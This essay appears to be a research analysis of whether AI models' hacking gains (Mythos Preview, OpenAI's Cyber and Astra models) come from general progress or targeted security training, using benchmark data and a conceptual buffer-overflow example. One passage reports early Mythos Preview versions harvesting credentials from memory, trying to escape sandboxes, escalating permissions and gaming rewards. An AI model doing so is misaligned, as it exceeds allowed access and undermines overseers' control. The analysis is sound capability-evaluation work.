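The comparison with ordinary software work is probably the best statistical evidence for the by-product view. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures task length in software engineering in a similar way. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results over the same period. The two organisations, using different tasks, therefore found nearly the same pace in cyber and in software.

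Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded AISI's cyber trend, and it's less clear that software skill kept up. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data only shortened the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. This could mean that cyber skill had pulled ahead, but a single model rarely moves a fitted trend much, and AISI gave no updated cyber figure. AISI's cyber tasks had also become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

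Anthropic's measure of general ability also rose faster than before. The company combines scores from hundreds of tests into one index. With Mythos Preview included, the index's recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the researchers divided the two periods. If general ability jumped, a jump in cyber skill is less surprising. But the estimate for Mythos Preview has wide error bars because few of the tests were hard enough for it. Most of the tests are also internal, so outsiders can't check how many measure security skill.

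Anthropic attributed the faster progress to specific advances by its human researchers but kept the details secret. If offensive skill is a by-product of general progress, those advances had nothing to do with security in particular, so publishing even a rough description of them would help test this view.

AISI's results also show how much a model can change late in its development. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved copy) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier copy. The newer copy also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier copy had never completed it. AISI did not report how Anthropic had changed the model between the two copies, but any training done in that time is an obvious possible cause.

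### The trend in late 2026

By December 2026, the models that had broken the trend in April no longer looked exceptional. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new cyber range that imitates a company network with stronger security and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

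AISI turned off the models' safeguards for the test, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI still regards the results as a minimum. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the pace since April "striking" and saw no evidence of a slowdown.

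Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a similar jump on other tests. Success on CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete attack, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

The way the models solved Zero Energy is better evidence of where their skill came from than how often they solved it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. If the by-product view is right, a model that had become better at research of any kind would show these general research habits. The models also drew on detailed knowledge of network protocols and operating systems,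 which could have come from pretraining or from security tasks. Help Net Security calls both Astra models "general-purpose", but that term describes what people can use a model for, and such a model may still have had plenty of security training.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

If better understanding of code produced the jump, Mythos Preview should have improved at finding flaws as well as exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked at the two skills separately. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, based on about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but Mythos Preview was very probably ahead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

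Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at records of real vulnerabilities. In April 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Both months followed the start of Project Glasswing, to which Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

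Some evidence suggests that other AI models would have found the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate the model, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large project. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

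Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test partly controls for differences in computing power, because each model got one run per entry point. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6, so it is probably better at finding flaws, although each of its runs may have used more computing power.

The uneven improvement is some evidence against the by-product view, but it doesn't refute it. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which left less room for improvement there. Writing an exploit also takes more steps than finding a flaw, so it benefits more from general reliability. Both explanations are reasonable, and the second fits the results in the table. But a developer that added exploit-writing tasks to its training would also expect exploitation to improve more than discovery.

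### Why a shared trend is weak evidence

Several developers have progressed at once, which seems to favour a general cause. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months, according to AISI figures that Help Net Security cites. If one company's special security training had produced the skill, its rivals should have taken longer to catch up, or not caught up at all.

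That argument works only if the rivals weren't doing security training too. AISI's trend begins with the reasoning models of late 2024, which developers trained largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Security tasks also suit this method, and by 2026 both Anthropic and Xiaomi had done some security training. If several companies added more security tasks with each new model, cyber skill would rise smoothly across the field, at roughly the same pace as coding skill. Distillation could also pass one company's security training on to others.

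Similar doubling times can't show which explanation is right, because general training and security training would have grown together. Comparing similar models with and without security training would be more useful, and Anthropic later came closer to doing this with Claude Opus 5.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have "these capabilities", directly after describing its success at writing exploits. That could also be true of a model trained to find and patch flaws, as Sonnet 4.5 was. Some readers took the statement to mean more than it did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all.

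Anthropic's system card doesn't establish whether the model's hacking skill came from security training or general progress, because almost any set of training tasks would fit its description. It describes the training data as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. After pretraining, the model underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it a good assistant.

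The statement is also consistent with incidental practice, and the system card contains some evidence of it. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used internally, sometimes got past obstacles in the way an attacker would. They searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and tried to get around sandboxes and give themselves more permissions. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was only trying to finish the tasks users had given it. Anthropic's researchers had seen loosely similar cases during training, in which the model gamed its rewards. Whenever such a shortcut earned a reward, the model was practising an attacker's skills in a task that nobody had designed as security training.

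Anthropic could fairly reply that this is what it means by general progress. Nobody chose those tasks to improve security skills, so they don't count as targeted training, and the statement would still be true. But then a developer that wanted to limit offensive skill would have to do more than leave out security tasks. It would also have to find and close the loopholes in its ordinary coding tasks, and the model would still learn a good deal about exploitation from debugging.

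## The view that targeted training explains the jumps

Millidge argued that when a model suddenly becomes much better at one thing, it is usually because its developer built training tasks for that skill, and seldom because the model is bigger or has a new design. Developers had already done this with mathematics and programming contests, and then with software engineering. Millidge suspected that Anthropic had now done it with security, and that this explained Mythos Preview's hacking skill. He had no inside information and called the argument highly speculative.

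General progress still plays a part in this account. Millidge guesses that Mythos Preview has around ten trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more, and that the extra size brought broad but modest gains. More practice on coding tasks would explain the strong coding scores, and training in the security environments would explain the jump in hacking skill.

### Why hacking is easy to train

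Working exploits are hard to write, but a program can easily check whether an exploit works, which is what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs. Open-source software provides a huge variety of targets, and Anthropic already had sandboxes and tools from training its coding agents.

Developers can also turn their own safety tests into training tasks with few changes. To measure a model's hacking skill, a developer sets up a vulnerable system, gives the model tools and scores the result automatically. A training environment needs the same parts, so Millidge thought Anthropic could have converted its tests with little effort. A converted test would no longer measure the model's skill fairly, though, because the model would have practised on it.

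Coding skill matters here because, in GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For n = 16, this is 1.6% when p is 0.1%, and 28% when p is 2%. So if coding practice takes a model from almost never succeeding to occasionally succeeding, the model can learn from many more security tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been at about that point, as it produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. If Millidge is right, security training and general training strengthened each other, and neither alone would have produced the jump.

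### Uneven gains

If a developer trained a model on security tasks, the model's security scores should rise much more than its other scores. Mythos Preview's results fit this pattern. As Millidge reads them, the model gained most in security, a good deal in coding and less in most other areas, and existing models still beat it in some areas.

However, the by-product view also expects security and coding skills to rise together, and a modest gain in reliability can produce a very large gain in scores on tests that require a complete exploit. Millidge's rule is also hard to refute, because any spike can be attributed to training on similar tasks as long as nobody outside the company can see the training data. Millidge gave the same explanation when Mythos Preview improved sharply on a test of tracing links through a very long text.

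OpenAI's models are a partial counterexample to this view. *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) reports three sharp jumps on a capture-the-flag test, with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. (Codex is OpenAI's line of coding agents.) OpenAI attributed the jumps to general progress. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes part of the latest gain to compaction, which lets a model condense its record of earlier work and continue when it runs out of space.

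All three jumps came before OpenAI announced any direct training in finding vulnerabilities. Security skill can apparently rise sharply without such training, although OpenAI did not rule out that these models had practised on capture-the-flag exercises.

### Have other models caught up?

Millidge also predicted that other developers would soon match Mythos Preview. He thought they lacked Anthropic's security environments, example solutions and sandboxes, which take effort to build but not enormous computing power. He thought existing open-weight models could probably reach a similar level within a year, by April 2027, if someone trained them in the same way.

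Another large company, OpenAI, soon reached a similar level of hacking skill. In June 2026 it described its GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. The same month, a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6% on CyberGym. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

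The evidence on open models is weaker. *CyberFactory*, which roughly followed the approach Millidge had in mind, reached 58.1% on CyberGym, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview, though the set-ups may have differed. The project used fine-tuning, whereas Millidge expected the big gains to come from reinforcement learning. CyberGym also tests only whether a model can trigger a flaw, so neither score shows whether an open model can match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

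AISI estimates that open models trail the leaders by four to six months, so they may have reached Mythos Preview's level by the autumn of 2026. But an average lag may not hold for a model so far above the trend.

Even a complete success would not settle the cause, because other models should also catch up if the by-product view is right. An open model that matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after security training, while still lagging well behind it in coding, would be stronger evidence.

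### What Anthropic's denial contradicts

When Millidge's post appeared, Anthropic had already stated publicly that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities. Millidge didn't discuss that statement, and wrote that as far as he could tell, nobody had said explicitly where the capabilities came from.

Anthropic's statement contradicts his central claim that the company had made training on cyberattacks a regular part of its process and that this training produced the jump. If Mythos Preview had practised writing exploits in many environments built for that purpose, the statement would be false on any ordinary reading.

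Other parts of Millidge's hypothesis could still be right. He thought that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than from pretraining a larger model, and the general improvements that Anthropic credited for the gain could have come from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The denial also doesn't rule out defensive training, which his hypothesis included alongside training in attack.

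His prediction about open models doesn't depend on whether the denial is true, because it concerns what security training could do for those models, whatever Anthropic did with its own.

The remaining, weaker hypothesis is that reinforcement learning on software tasks, perhaps including some defensive security work, produced the jump. This is the same as the by-product view unless the tasks did include security work, in which case outsiders would need to know how much.

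### GPT-5.3-Codex, a declared case

OpenAI has been more open about GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (5 February 2026), it described the model as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

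OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.2-Codex, released seven weeks earlier, on three kinds of security test. It also includes results from Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking skills. The last three rows of the table come from the launch post and cover general work.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
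| Professional capture-the-flag | Solve hard exercises from public contests | – | No material change |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber ranges | Carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | Find flaws and write exploits | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, network attack simulation | Explore and attack networked systems | 68% | 86% |
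| Irregular, evasion | Get past monitoring and defences | 52% | 53% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in software projects | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks in a command-line terminal | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 38.2% | 64.7% |

These results fit poorly with the expectation that targeted training improves the targeted skill. OpenAI trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but scores on the tests closest to that skill hardly changed, and Irregular's score for that skill fell slightly. The big gains were in long attacks on networks and in ordinary computer work.

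### Ceilings and the way tests count success

One possible reason is that some tests had little room for improvement. GPT-5.2-Codex already scored 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI tested each model on 34 web applications three times each, so the rise to 90% is about three more successes in 102 attempts.

The capture-the-flag test has a less obvious ceiling. It measures whether the model solves an exercise at least once in 12 attempts, so a model can become clearly more reliable while its score hardly changes. By the formula above, a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts at an exercise has a 98.6% chance of passing it. If training raises its success rate to 40%, that chance rises only to 99.8%.

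OpenAI's launch post shows capture-the-flag scores rising from 67.4% to 77.6%, while its system card reports no material change in peak performance. The difference may come from how OpenAI counted attempts, which it doesn't state in the launch post. If the launch post's score came from fewer attempts per exercise than the system card's, it would reflect a gain in reliability that the system card's measure misses. The model may therefore have improved at these exercises even though its peak performance did not materially change.

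A ceiling effect doesn't explain Irregular's result for vulnerability research, since a score of 75% left plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.5 later reached 92% in the same category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

But the small drop in Irregular's score may mean nothing either. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex program with web search on, and used its own software, or harness, for the older models. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up or asked for hints, the testers told it to continue.

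The scores are sensitive to such choices. In December, Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex 80% on vulnerability research and 79% on network attacks, using only medium and hard tasks. In the February re-run, the same model scored 75% and 68%. Because one model's score changed by as much as 11 points between runs, a 3-point difference between two models is hard to interpret. The change also casts some doubt on the 18-point gain in network attacks.

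### Longer tasks and the choice of scenarios

Better general skill at long tasks could explain much of the gain on the cyber ranges. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 27 points on the ranges and 26.5 points at operating a desktop computer, which has little to do with finding vulnerabilities. It also gained 13.3 points at terminal work. Its SWE-Bench Pro score barely changed, so the model seems to have improved more at carrying out long sequences of actions than at fixing code.

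The ranges also make a small improvement look large. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so if its chance of success on each attempt rises from 2% to 10%, its chance of passing rises from 28% to 81%. There were only 15 scenarios, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points, and the overall gain was from 8 scenarios to 12.

The choice of scenarios mattered too. OpenAI had added four since December, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of them. On the 11 older ones, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released in November 2025, had passed 9. Measured against that model on those scenarios, the new one gained a single scenario. (OpenAI had meanwhile closed an unintended route through one of them.)

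GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of these models to solve three scenarios, which required different skills. In "Medium Command and Control", the model had to control a computer through unreliable connections, which involved a lot of waiting and guessing. The attack was fairly simple, so success depended mostly on persistence.

"Binary Exploitation" is closer to what OpenAI trained. The model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned without the source code, and exploit it. Earlier models succeeded only when the testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In "Firewall Evasion", the model found a flaw in a network service by probing it directly.

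GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that the older model had passed. Security training may have helped with at least two of those five. A range tests many skills at once, including finding flaws, and the overall score doesn't separate them.

None of OpenAI's three tests closely matches the training OpenAI described, either. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench without giving the model the source code, so the model had to probe each website from outside. If OpenAI mainly trained the model to find flaws by reading large codebases, the benefit might not show up in that test. A test like Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz experiment, with equal effort for both models, would have been more informative.

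OpenAI has not published how much security training it did, what kinds of task it used, or how a version without that training scored. The case therefore doesn't refute Millidge, who meant a large amount of practice at attacks. But it does show that a developer's statement that it trained a model on security is a poor guide to which of the model's scores will rise.

### OpenAI's later security models

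From April 2026, OpenAI released specialised versions of its general models to vetted defenders. Comparing each specialised model with the general one it came from is much closer to an ablation than comparing two releases.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities", including analysing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also trained it to refuse fewer requests. The same announcement linked progress in security to steady improvements in agentic coding, so the company evidently considered both causes important.

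OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, from May, mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A model that refuses a task fails it, so removing refusals can raise a score without adding skill.

The full version followed in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes it as more permissive and more capable, but doesn't explain how OpenAI trained it. The model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller on CyberGym, from 81.8% to 85.6%, and on SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for vulnerabilities in complex software, from 63.1% to 69.8%.

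The largest gain was in writing exploits, as Millidge's hypothesis would predict if OpenAI had trained the model for that. Part of the gain may come from fewer refusals. Comparing the full version with the May preview, which was already permissive, would help separate skill from willingness, but OpenAI quoted scores that compare the full version with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, is the clearest case of training for attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company trained to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and to develop exploit chains, which combine several flaws. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real software in April, the model's main weakness was its judgement in developing exploits, such as choosing which crashes to pursue. The later training addressed this weakness, which fits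 Millidge's idea that safety testing and training influence each other.

| Test | Better model | OpenAI's explanation or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Training aimed at exploit development |
| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised training |
| Finding flaws and writing reports | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports |
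| ExploitBench, 300 turns | GPT-5.6 Sol | The gap narrowed with 600 turns |

These results support a modest version of the targeted-training view. Security training improved the model on some of the tasks OpenAI had trained for, but didn't make it better at exploitation in general. The specialised model did worse within the standard limit on ExploitBench, which is harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more of the browser engine's defences on and gives the model less information about the flaw.

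Refusals again complicate the comparison. On an internal set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tended to reason at greater length, and either difference could account for some of its advantage.

GPT-5.6 Sol may not be a model without security training, either. OpenAI had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities months earlier, and may have kept such tasks in its general models. If so, the comparison measures

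C(g, s + extra) − C(g, s),

the effect of adding more security training to a model that already had some. The first batch of training could have had a much larger effect than the extra batch, and this comparison would miss it.

OpenAI's largest reported jump then came from a general model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that early tests of the model showed significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. The model later scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

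Astra might have seen the test's older flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that became public between June and August 2026. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer tokens, and found two other flaws during the test. Remembering published solutions is therefore unlikely to explain most of its lead.

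Astra's score on another test, ExploitGym, is not comparable with GPT-5.5-Cyber's score from June, because OpenAI had rebuilt its version of the test by August. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra 42.4%, while GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5%.

Astra's rise in both coding and security fits the by-product view, but heavy training on both could also explain it. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but gives no indication of whether any of the tasks involved security.

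## Whether training for defence also trains for attack

Developers that describe their security training as defensive usually leave exploits out of it. If attack skill comes only from practising attacks, such training helps defenders without helping attackers. If practising defence also builds attack skill, leaving out exploits limits the help to attackers but doesn't prevent it.

### The case for each view

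One argument for separating defensive training from offensive training is that defenders and attackers need different things. A maintainer needs a list of real flaws and patches that don't break the program, while an attacker needs one exploit that works. Writing exploits also requires its own techniques, and a model that never practises them may remain unreliable at the task.

The training tasks in *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) go no further than crashing a program. They include inputs that prove that a flaw exists and that an outsider can reach it, but "without delivering a malicious payload".

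Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, call it "structurally impossible" to optimise one model for both attack and defence. They argue that a model trained to avoid false alarms will refuse to write exploits, and vice versa. They trained two versions of an open model with 80 billion parameters. The attack version was trained mainly on records of authorised exploit discovery, and the defence version on judging reports, tracing causes, patching and hardening systems.

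But that argument is about how cautious a model is, and a cautious model may still know how to exploit a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview is a counterexample. Epoch AI concluded that it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, and it also wrote far more exploits.

The opposing view is that finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw all require the same understanding of code. The model has to know how data moves through the program, what the programmer assumed about that data, and what happens when the assumption is wrong. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* takes this view, describing triggering a known bug as the skill underlying exploit development, capture-the-flag exercises and privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than a user should have). Carlini and colleagues also attributed Mythos Preview's ability to patch and exploit flaws to the same general improvements.

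*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) combines parts of both views. It argues that defenders need agents that can attack, but would keep those agents inside restricted test networks and have defenders study the logs of their attacks. Separate agents that only detect flaws, trace their causes and repair them could be released to the public, which the paper considers safe. That is true only if the defensive agents don't pick up much attack skill from their training. The paper also proposes testing every version of a model for attack skill before deciding who may use it, and these tests could catch a defensive agent that had learned to attack.

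### A missing length check

A small example shows where the skills overlap. Suppose a program receives messages, and each message begins with a number that states its length. The program copies that many bytes into a space that holds 64:

```
n = length stated in the message
copy n bytes of the message into a 64-byte space
```

The programmer forgot to check that *n* is no more than 64.

To notice the flaw, the model has to see that the sender chooses *n*, that the space has a fixed size, and that the function doesn't compare the two. It also has to read the code that calls the function, because a check there would make the copy safe.

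To trigger a crash, the model writes a message that passes any earlier format checks and states a length well above 64. The program then writes past the end of the space, and a sanitizer stops it and reports the error.

Lbath and colleagues had AI agents create training tasks by weakening security checks in real C and C++ programs, for example by removing a length check. The agents also had to supply an input that triggered each new flaw. Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts passed every validation check, and attempts most often failed because the input didn't trigger the flaw.

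Without a sanitizer, the program may crash long after the copy that damaged its memory, when unrelated code reads that memory. To explain the crash, the model has to work backwards to the copy and conclude that the program used a length from untrusted input without checking it.

The obvious patch is to reject any message with *n* above 64. But if some legitimate messages are longer than that, rejecting them would break the program, and the right patch is to make the space bigger. To choose between these patches, the model has to know what the program is for, which an attacker can mostly ignore.

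**Turning the flaw into an exploit.** An exploit has to produce an effect the attacker chose rather than just a crash. The model has to work out what the program keeps near the 64-byte space and whether changing it would be useful. It also has to get past the protections that compilers and operating systems add against this kind of error, and make the exploit work reliably on someone else's machine. Many flaws can't be turned into exploits at all.

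| Knowledge | Noticing | Triggering | Explaining | Patching | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender controls the length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The space holds 64 bytes and nothing checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How a message reaches the copy | Some | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| What the extra bytes overwrite | – | – | Some | – | Yes |
| What legitimate messages look like | – | Some | – | Yes | Some |
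| How to turn the overwrite into a chosen effect | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| How to get past memory protections | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| How to make the attack reliable elsewhere | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Only the last three rows are specific to exploitation, and the disagreement is mostly about how hard those skills are to learn. If a model needs a lot of practice to learn them, leaving that practice out of training does restrict its ability to exploit vulnerabilities. If it can learn them from public writing, as Carlini and colleagues' description of the work as "mostly mechanical" suggests, the restriction is weak.

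For at least one recent agent, the main obstacle is still exploiting a flaw after identifying it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gives agents two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a patch, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent identified the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20%. If it had identified every flaw and exploited the same proportion of them, its exploit rate would have risen only to about 23%. When the testers turned on standard memory protections, the agent exploited only 2 of the 20 programs it had exploited before.

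*CyberBinGym* also shows that a finished patch can help an attacker. On 20 tasks, the agent exploited the flaw in 10% when it had only the vulnerable program and in 25% when it also had the patched one. The difference is three tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The patch helps because it shows the attacker where the flaw is.

### Why attack scores can rise without practice at exploits

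To attack a program with no known flaws, a model has to find a flaw, trigger it and exploit it. If the chances of success at these steps are *f*, *t* and *e*, the chance of a complete attack is

f × t × e.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defensive training raises *f* from 0.3 to 0.6 and *t* from 0.5 to 0.8, but leaves *e* at 0.1. The chance of a complete attack more than triples, from 1.5% to 4.8%, although the model is no better at writing exploits.

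So even if exploit-writing is a completely separate skill, a developer can't expect defensive training to leave attack success unchanged. Attack success should rise most in models that are still poor at finding flaws. A model like the best agent in *CyberBinGym*, which already identifies most flaws, has little left to gain from getting better at finding them.

It also means a higher score on a complete attack doesn't show that defensive training taught the model to write exploits. To find out, testers have to give the model the flaw and measure *e* alone. *ExploitGym* (2026) comes close to this by giving agents known vulnerabilities to turn into working attacks.

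### Claude Sonnet 4.5: training that left out exploits

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, is the main case in which a developer announced both what it had trained a model to do and what it had left out. A small team at Anthropic trained the model to find flaws, patch them and test simulated infrastructure, and "deliberately avoided enhancements that clearly favor offensive work".

Testing infrastructure for weaknesses is much closer to attack than patching is. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic called it "basic penetration testing", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to learn how an intruder might get in. Defenders do this routinely, but it can involve the same steps as a real attack. The word "clearly" in Anthropic's description allows for such dual-use tasks.

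Sonnet 4.5's scores on attack-related tests rose sharply. Anthropic tested it on 37 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems from past competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, or about 28 of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%, or about 13. Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months before Sonnet 4.5, did worse with ten attempts than Sonnet 4.5 did with one.

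Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* found a similar improvement on harder, private challenges in exploitation, network attacks and evasion. Sonnet 4.5 beat earlier models in nearly all categories and difficulty levels, but still failed most of the hard challenges. In some runs it listed several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them. CyberScoop reports that Sonnet 4.5 also consistently outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 at attacking simulated networks in tests Anthropic ran with Carnegie Mellon University.

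It is tempting to read this as proof that defensive training produced attack skill, but general ability rose over the same period. Let g₁ be the general training of Sonnet 3.7 and g₂ that of Sonnet 4.5, and suppose that only Sonnet 4.5 had security training *s*. The gain of 40.6 points on Cybench is then the sum of two parts:

[C(g₂, 0) − C(g₁, 0)] + [C(g₂, s) − C(g₂, 0)].

General progress alone would have produced part of a model's hacking skill, and the security team added the rest. Anthropic published only the total. It described the capture-the-flag skill of its earlier models as a by-product of general progress, so general progress probably accounts for a substantial part. It later credited the security skill of Claude Opus 5 to general gains as well.

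The comparison with Opus 4.1 is more informative, because only two months separate the models. Sonnet 4.5 overtook Opus 4.1 despite being cheaper, and Anthropic credited the security team's work. But Sonnet 4.5 had also improved at software engineering, so even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the security work from the effect of better coding.

A high Cybench score doesn't have to come from exploit-writing, because capture-the-flag exercises also include a lot of analysis. In one challenge, Claude took 38 minutes to extract malware from network traffic and decrypt it, which is ordinary work for a defender. The team may have improved the model directly at such tasks, which would explain the gain without any transfer from defence to attack.

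The scores closest to the team's goals also went up. On CyberGym, with a limit of $2 per vulnerability, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of known flaws, the best result at the time. It found new vulnerabilities in 5% of the projects, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts, at about $45 per task, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 66.7% of known flaws and found new ones in more than 33% of the projects. Anthropic's patching test, which found a 15% match to human patches, included no earlier model for comparison. None of these results separates the effect of the team's work from general progress.

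### Claude Opus 4.7: an attempt to hold attack skill down

In April 2026, a week after announcing that it would limit access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. During training, Anthropic had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them without lowering its other abilities.

Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it reduced the model's security skills. It could have removed security material from the training data, dropped security tasks from reinforcement learning, or trained the finished model to do worse at them. The method matters because a model trained to give up or perform badly may keep a latent skill that could be recovered, unlike a model that never learned it.

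In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi collected the security scores from Anthropic's system card, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the coding scores.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% | thezvi |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% | thezvi |
| Firefox 147, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | – | thezvi |
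| Firefox 147, full success | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% | thezvi |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | The Decoder |

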